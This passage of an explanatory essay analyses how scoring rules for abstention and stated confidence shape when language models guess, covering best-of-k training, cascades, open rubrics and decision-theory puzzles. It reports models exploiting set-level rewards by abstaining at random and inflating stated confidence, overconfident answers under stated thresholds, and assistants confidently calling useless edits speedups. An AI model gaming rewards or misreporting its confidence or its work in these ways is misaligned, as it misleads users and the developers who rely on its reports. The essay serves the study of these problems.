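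They also show how stated confidence relates to the three-level reward. Suppose a grader draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and accepts the model's answer only if its stated confidence q is above t. An accepted answer earns 2(1 − t) if it is right and −2t if it is wrong, and a withheld answer earns 0. Averaged over all thresholds, a correct answer earns 2q − q², which equals 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². These are RLCR's rewards, so training for honest confidence is equivalent to training the decision to answer or abstain at every threshold together. Tan and colleagues prove a general version in which the developer can give some thresholds more weight than others.

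### Why the penalty must fall on each attempt

None of these rewards works as intended if training counts only the best attempt in a set. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3, and abstaining scores 0. If a guess has a 20% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so a model with one attempt should abstain. But suppose training gives a set of eight attempts the score of its best one. Eight guesses include a correct one 83% of the time and otherwise score −3, for an expected score of 0.33. If one attempt abstains instead, the set scores at least 0. The other seven guesses include a correct one 79% of the time, so the expected score rises to 0.79.

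| Eight attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Expected score of the best attempt | Average score over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight guesses | 0.83 | 0.33 | −2.20 |
| Seven guesses, one abstention | 0.79 | 0.79 | −1.93 |
| One guess, seven abstentions | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.28 |
| Eight abstentions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one attempt abstains, the whole set avoids the penalty, so the other attempts can guess freely. Because the attempts are independent, the model can't ensure that exactly one abstains, but it can learn to abstain at random. In this example, the best policy is to answer about 75% of the time, which gives an expected score of 0.68. Even if each guess had only a 2% chance of being right, the best policy would be to answer about half the time. A developer who saw these abstentions might think that the penalty was working, but when the model had only one attempt, it would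 guess on many questions where it should always abstain.

Stated confidence is distorted in a similar way. Suppose the set earns the best RLCR reward among its eight attempts, and all eight have the same stated confidence. The expected reward is highest when that confidence is 83%, the chance that at least one attempt is right, although each has only a 20% chance. If one attempt has a stated confidence of 0% instead, it provides the same insurance as an abstention, and the best stated confidence for the other seven is 100%.

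Penalizing each attempt for its own errors means a correct attempt no longer cancels the penalty for wrong ones, but it also discourages guesses that a verifier could have used, as does the deduction per guess considered earlier. If each guess has a 20% chance of being right and the penalty per error is above 0.25, abstaining has a higher expected reward than making even one guess. The penalty of 3 that protects a single-attempt user would therefore lower the chance of success in best-of-eight use from 83% to zero.

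Honest confidence labels avoid much of this conflict if training scores the confidence in each attempt separately, since a labelled guess is useful with or without a verifier. RLCR alone still favours the single most likely date, so a developer who also wants varied dates would have to add a reward for the set of attempts. None of the studies described here tests that combination. A developer could also use a separate selector for single attempts and switch it off when a verifier checks the answers.

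### Sending questions elsewhere

A program can also use a model's abstentions to decide what to do next. Suppose a small model answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 54 right and abstains on the other 40. A larger model, which costs ten times as much per question, gets 28 of those 40 right. Together they answer 82 correctly at half the cost of sending all 100 questions to the larger model. If the small model had guessed on the 40 questions, the program would have had no way to tell which ones to pass on.

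Models trained with different penalties for wrong answers, like those in Reinforced Hesitation, can form such a cascade. The model with the highest penalty tries first, and whenever a model abstains, the question goes to one with a lower penalty. The user gets a reliable answer where one is available and a riskier guess otherwise. The system should report which model answered, because an answer from the last model is less trustworthy.

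A program can also ask the same model again until it answers. This produces more answers but usually makes them less accurate. Suppose a model answers 90% of the time on half the questions, and 95% of those answers are right. On the other half, it answers 20% of the time, and 25% of those answers are right. With one attempt per question, 82% of its answers are right. If the program asks up to four times, the share of questions answered rises from 55% to 80%, but only 69% of the answers are right. Most of the extra answers are guesses on questions where the model was right to abstain.

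Stated confidence gives the program more information. Without a verifier, a program can take several attempts and weight each answer's vote by its stated confidence. When Damani and colleagues tested this with the RLCR model, the weighted vote was more accurate across seven benchmarks than either a plain majority vote or the single most confident answer. With a verifier, the program can use stated confidence to help decide when to stop. If an attempt costs 2% of the value of a correct answer, another attempt is worthwhile when the model honestly states 20% confidence, but not when it states 1%.

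## A model that does not know how many attempts it has

A penalty of 3 for every wrong answer protects someone who sees one unchecked response, but it hurts a program that runs eight attempts and has a verifier to reject the wrong ones. One model often has to serve both, and the prompt may not show which one it is serving. A program can get its eight attempts by sending the same question eight times, so each attempt starts from the text that a single user would have typed, and a model with the same weights has the same chance of answering in both cases.

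### The best compromise

Suppose that a share s of questions allows a single attempt, with a penalty of 3 for an error. The other questions allow eight independent attempts, with a perfect verifier and no penalty for failures. On every question, an answer has a 20% chance of being right. The model answers with probability g and otherwise abstains.

As in the previous section, a single answer scores −2.2 on average. In best-of-eight use, each attempt is correct with probability 0.2g. The average score per question is therefore

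s × g × (−2.2) + (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − 0.2g)^8].

A small increase in g loses 2.2s per unit on the single-attempt questions and gains 1.6(1 − s)(1 − 0.2g)^7 on the others. The gain shrinks as g grows, because another guess helps only if the other seven attempts fail. If s is below about 0.13, the gain exceeds the loss even at g = 1, so the model should always answer. If s is above about 0.42, the loss exceeds the gain even at g = 0, so it should always abstain. Between these limits, it does best to randomize between answering and abstaining.

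| Single-attempt questions | Best chance of answering | Score at that chance | Score if it always answers | Score if it knows which use it is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 53% | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 6% | 0.00 | −0.38 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 | −0.68 | 0.42 |

When 25% of questions are single-attempt, the compromise works poorly for both groups. Out of 100 single-attempt users, 53 receive an answer, and about 42 of those answers are wrong. The program with a verifier succeeds on 59% of its questions, compared with 83% if the model always guessed. A model given the number of attempts would abstain for the single-attempt users and guess for the program, scoring four times as much as the best compromise.

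Single-attempt use looks rare when you count attempts instead of questions. Out of 100 questions, 25 produce one attempt each and 75 produce eight each, so only 25 of the 625 attempts, or 4%, go straight to a user. The best policy here is to abstain almost half the time, but a developer who saw in the logs that a verifier had checked 96% of the model's attempts might conclude that guessing was harmless.

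The limits depend on the penalty. With a penalty of 1, the model should always answer until single-attempt questions reach 36% of the total, and answer some of the time until they reach 73%. The limits also depend on the model's chance of being right. With a penalty of 3 and 25% single-attempt questions, the model should always abstain when that chance is below about 11% and always answer when it is above 75%. Random abstention helps only between those values.

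### What one attempt should assume

The calculation assumes that a developer chooses g in advance. A model that reasons before answering could also try to work out the best choice during an attempt, without knowing whether there are other attempts. The result then depends on the probability the model assigns to each use.

Economists studied this kind of problem before language models existed. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein describe an absent-minded driver on a motorway with two exits. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second takes him home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look alike, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He therefore has to behave the same way at both, as the model does in both uses.

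If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, his expected payoff is 4c(1 − c) + c², or 4c − 3c². This is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing yields 1 and always exiting yields 0, so the driver too does best by choosing at random.

The paradox appears once he is on the road. Under the best plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two drives out of three. When he arrives at an exit, it therefore seems to be the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. If he now chooses a new c for this exit and any later one, his expected payoff is

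0.6(4c − 3c²) + 0.4(4 − 3c),

which is highest at c = 1/3. He wants to abandon the plan, although he has learned nothing that he didn't expect when he made it. If he always gave in to this reasoning, his average payoff would fall from 4/3 to 1.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that a decision at one exit changes what happens only at that exit, so the driver should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he continues now and follows the plan elsewhere, he gets an average of 2 from the first exit and 1 from the second, so continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, or 1.6. Exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4, which is also 1.6. This resolves the paradox, because he has no reason to depart from the plan.

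The same reasoning applies to the model. Suppose 25 of 100 questions get a single attempt, the other 75 get eight attempts each, and all other attempts answer 53% of the time. Answering instead of abstaining loses 2.2 points on a single-attempt question. On a best-of-eight question, it gains about 0.092 points, which is the 0.2 chance that the answer is right times the 0.458 chance that the other seven attempts all fail. Weighted by the number of attempts, the loss is 25 × 2.2 = 55 and the gain is 600 × 0.092, also about 55. Because these cancel out, an attempt can't improve the expected score by departing from the best compromise.

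This agreement no longer holds if the model weights by questions instead of attempts. The gain is then at most 75 × 0.2 = 15, even if the model abstains on every other attempt, while the loss is still 55. The model would therefore always abstain, and the program with a verifier would never receive an answer.

Philosophers disagree about which weighting is right. Their standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep, then toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. In *Self-locating Belief and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Elga (2000) argues that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third, since over many repetitions a third of her wakings follow heads. In *Sleeping Beauty: Reply to Elga*, Lewis (2001) argues for one half, because she knew she would be woken and has learned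 nothing about the coin. An attempt in the example has a 4% chance of being the only one by Elga's reasoning and a 25% chance by Lewis's.

The score can't settle this dispute, because the right policy also depends on what one attempt's choice is assumed to change. Aumann, Hart and Perry assume that it changes only that attempt's action. But all eight attempts come from the same model and prompt, so reasoning that leads to a choice in one may well lead to the same choice in the others. The table shows the recommended policy for each combination when 25% of questions are single-attempt.

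| How the model weights the two uses | If its choice changes only this attempt | If its choice changes all attempts together |
|---|---|---|
| By questions, 25 to 75 | Always abstain (score 0) | Answer 53% of the time (score 0.15) |
| By attempts, 25 to 600 | Answer 53% of the time (score 0.15) | Always answer (score 0.07) |

Two combinations reach the best compromise. The bottom-right combination counts the eight attempts twice, once in the weights and once in the effect of the choice. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver makes the same mistake.

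A developer who trains one model for both uses also chooses these weights, perhaps without noticing. Suppose the training rewards each attempt in a set of eight for its marginal value. If the update adds up the contributions of all eight attempts, it pushes the model towards the best compromise. If it averages them, as group-based algorithms often do, best-of-eight questions have only an eighth of the influence they would have had, and the model in the example would learn to abstain every time.

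### Stating the scoring in the question

A model doesn't need to reason about these weights if the prompt specifies how its answer will be used. Kalai and colleagues propose a version of this for evaluations, called an open rubric, in which the question includes the scoring for correct answers, errors and abstentions. A closed rubric leaves this out. They compare models to students, who guess in exams that don't penalise errors but not in everyday conversation. They argue that models end up "always in exam mode" because most benchmarks reward accuracy without mentioning the scoring.

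An open rubric can state either the error penalty or the equivalent credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues chose the credit for their main experiment because it is easier to apply. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A small comparison suggested that the penalty wording worked about as well.

The experiment used the same four models, SimpleQA questions and two-draw consistency check as the earlier closed-rubric runs. This time the researchers added the scoring to each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table shows average scores per question, with the model alone before the arrow and the model with the check after it.

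| Model | No penalty, scoring unstated | No penalty, scoring stated | Penalty 1, scoring unstated | Penalty 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

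Stating a penalty of 1 raised every model's score, even without the check. Grok 4 gained the most, going from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 had declined a third of the questions when the scoring was unstated, and its accuracy rose by nine percentage points when it was told that there was no penalty and that it should guess. Changing the instructions can therefore make a model more or less cautious without retraining.

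The consistency check shows why this matters for rankings. It lowers every model's accuracy when the scoring is unstated, but when the scoring is stated, it raises the score at every penalty tested, including zero.

Part of that reversal comes from a change in the check. When the instructions ruled out abstaining, the program had the model pick the better of two conflicting answers instead of replacing them with "I don't know". This added one or two percentage points of accuracy. The open rubric helped by making clear which procedure to use, but even with it, abstaining can't improve an accuracy score.

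Stating the penalty in the prompt did not fully replace the check either. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.28 with the check alone and 0.18 with the stated scoring alone. Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher with the check, while the two methods were about equal for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. However, stating the scoring only adds a sentence to the prompt, while the check requires extra calls to the model.

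An open rubric with no penalty gives a model the right reason to guess in best-of-k use, but it doesn't include the number of attempts. In the earlier birthday example, a model that knows only that errors aren't penalized should answer 4 March every time. If it also knows that it is making one of four attempts, it should vary its dates. Kalai and colleagues varied the penalty but not the number of attempts, so their experiment doesn't test whether models would use that information.

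### Overconfidence under a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues report that raising the stated threshold, and with it the penalty, made the models abstain more often in all cases but one. But they still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, lower than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model made more than one error for every three correct answers. Fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right, even though its instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right.

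Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, and it probably is in large part. But a model could also produce the same score by judging its chances correctly and failing to apply the threshold. An evaluator could separate the two by asking the model to state its confidence with each answer. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% were right only 60% of the time, the model would be overconfident. If it answered despite stating a confidence below the threshold, such as 60%, it would be failing to apply the threshold. Better instructions might fix the second problem but not the first.

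Training can make a model follow stated thresholds more closely, as the RLEC method of He and colleagues did. This training did little to reduce accuracy when models were told to answer everything. With the threshold at zero, their 4-billion-parameter model answered 57.4% of test questions correctly, compared with 58.2% for a version trained on binary rewards. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%. These results cover single attempts, so they don't rule out a loss of variety that would hurt best-of-k use.

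The larger model kept to its thresholds better on some subjects than on others. He and colleagues requested ten levels of accuracy, from 0 to 90%, and measured how far the model's answers fell short on average. Across all test questions, the shortfall was only 0.1 percentage points. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, it was 36.8 points, almost the same as the 37.2 points for the model trained on binary rewards.

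The model did respond to the instructions on those questions. It scored −0.13, compared with −0.31 for the binary-trained model, largely because it answered less often. But the answers it still gave seem to have been hardly more reliable than before. On competition maths, by contrast, raising a low threshold removed many wrong answers and very few right ones. A stated rule is most useful when the model has some way to tell its good answers from its bad ones, and a model can check a calculation more easily than a date it only partly remembers.

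Code optimisation is closer to the two-use problem. A search system such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve generates many versions of a program and evaluates them automatically, so a useless edit uses only computing time. A coding assistant may receive the same request to speed up code from a programmer who will run the unit tests but never measure the speed. If the code is already as fast as it can be, an edit that the assistant confidently calls a speedup passes the tests and wastes the reviewer's time.

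Wilson, Kaiser and Musau (2026), in *Efficiency Hallucination*, tested this in a small pilot. They gave nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families an efficient solution and a deliberately slow one to each of five programming problems. One prompt just asked for faster code. The other told the model to suggest an edit only if it was more than 90% confident of an improvement, and otherwise to report that the code was already optimal.

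With the plain request, every model edited every program. With the 90% rule, the models left the efficient code unchanged in 20 of 45 trials (44%) and still edited the slow code in all 45. GPT-5.4 Mini left all five efficient programs unchanged, while Gemini 3.5 Flash edited all five. The results varied as much by program as by model. Eight of the nine models left one short loop unchanged, but only one did so for a solution with nested loops that looked easier to improve.

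Wilson and colleagues conclude that the rule improved judgement without reducing the models' ability to optimise. But the slow programs were obviously slow, so they provide little evidence about whether the rule makes models abstain needlessly on borderline cases. Some of the improvement may also have come from giving the models the option of leaving the code alone, which the plain request did not do. A third prompt that offered this option without mentioning 90% could have shown how much.

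The models also fell short of the 90% threshold, assuming that every edit to slow code improved it and no edit to efficient code did. On that assumption, 45 of the 70 edits made under the rule were worthwhile, or 64%. That share depends on the mix of programs, and the same behaviour would have met the threshold if no more than about one program in six had been efficient to begin with. Wilson and colleagues didn't measure whether the edits to efficient code made it faster. Each model received only five efficient programs, so the differences between individual models may be due to chance.

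### When nobody states the stakes

People rarely attach a confidence threshold to a question, so closed rubrics are closer to how people use models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. A closed rubric with suitable scores could also test whether a model can judge for itself how much harm an error would do.

An application's developer is better placed than its user to supply the missing information. The developer can state in every prompt that the program runs eight attempts, or that users of a chat service will see the response unchecked. To decide whether to answer, the model needs only a confidence threshold that accounts for the verifier's reliability. The developer still can't anticipate how much an error would harm each user, since the same chat service may receive a quiz question and a question about drug doses.

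The prompt has to describe the setup accurately. If it wrongly describes a best-of-eight program as single-attempt, a model with a 20% chance of being right abstains every time. If it wrongly states that there is a verifier, each guess loses the user an average of 2.2 points. This could easily happen when a developer copies a prompt from a test system into a product.

The limits from the compromise also show how many false promises a model should tolerate. Suppose some of the prompts that promise eight attempts and a verifier actually come from single users. The model should still always guess if these prompts are fewer than 13% of those that carry the promise, but it should ignore the promise and abstain if they are more than 42%.

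The statement also has to be true during training. If the prompt mentions a penalty of 3 but the reward is binary, guessing still earns more than abstaining, and the model learns to ignore the penalty. The same can happen when the reward is correct but the algorithm discards its size, as it does when it divides by the standard deviation, a step that He and colleagues removed.

A model that isn't told how many attempts it has may still be able to infer this from the prompt. Suppose 90% of best-of-eight prompts include unit tests, but only 10% of single-attempt prompts do. If 25% of questions are single-attempt, fewer than 4% of the prompts with tests come from single-attempt users, so the model should always guess on those prompts. Of the prompts without tests, 75% come from single-attempt users, so it should abstain. This policy scores 0.51, far above the 0.15 of the best compromise and not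 much below the 0.62 of a model that is always told the number of attempts. The drawback is that the 10% of single-attempt users whose prompts include tests receive guesses, because their questions look like ones a verifier will check.

An honest confidence label works for both single and repeated attempts, so the missing information about the number of attempts matters less. If the model marks every guess as 20% likely to be right and all single-attempt users disregard the guess, the average score is 0.62, the same as if the model had been told how many attempts it had. Some of these users will act on the guess anyway and lose an average of 2.2 points each. The labelled guess still beats the best unlabelled compromise unless more than about 86% of single-attempt users ignore the label.
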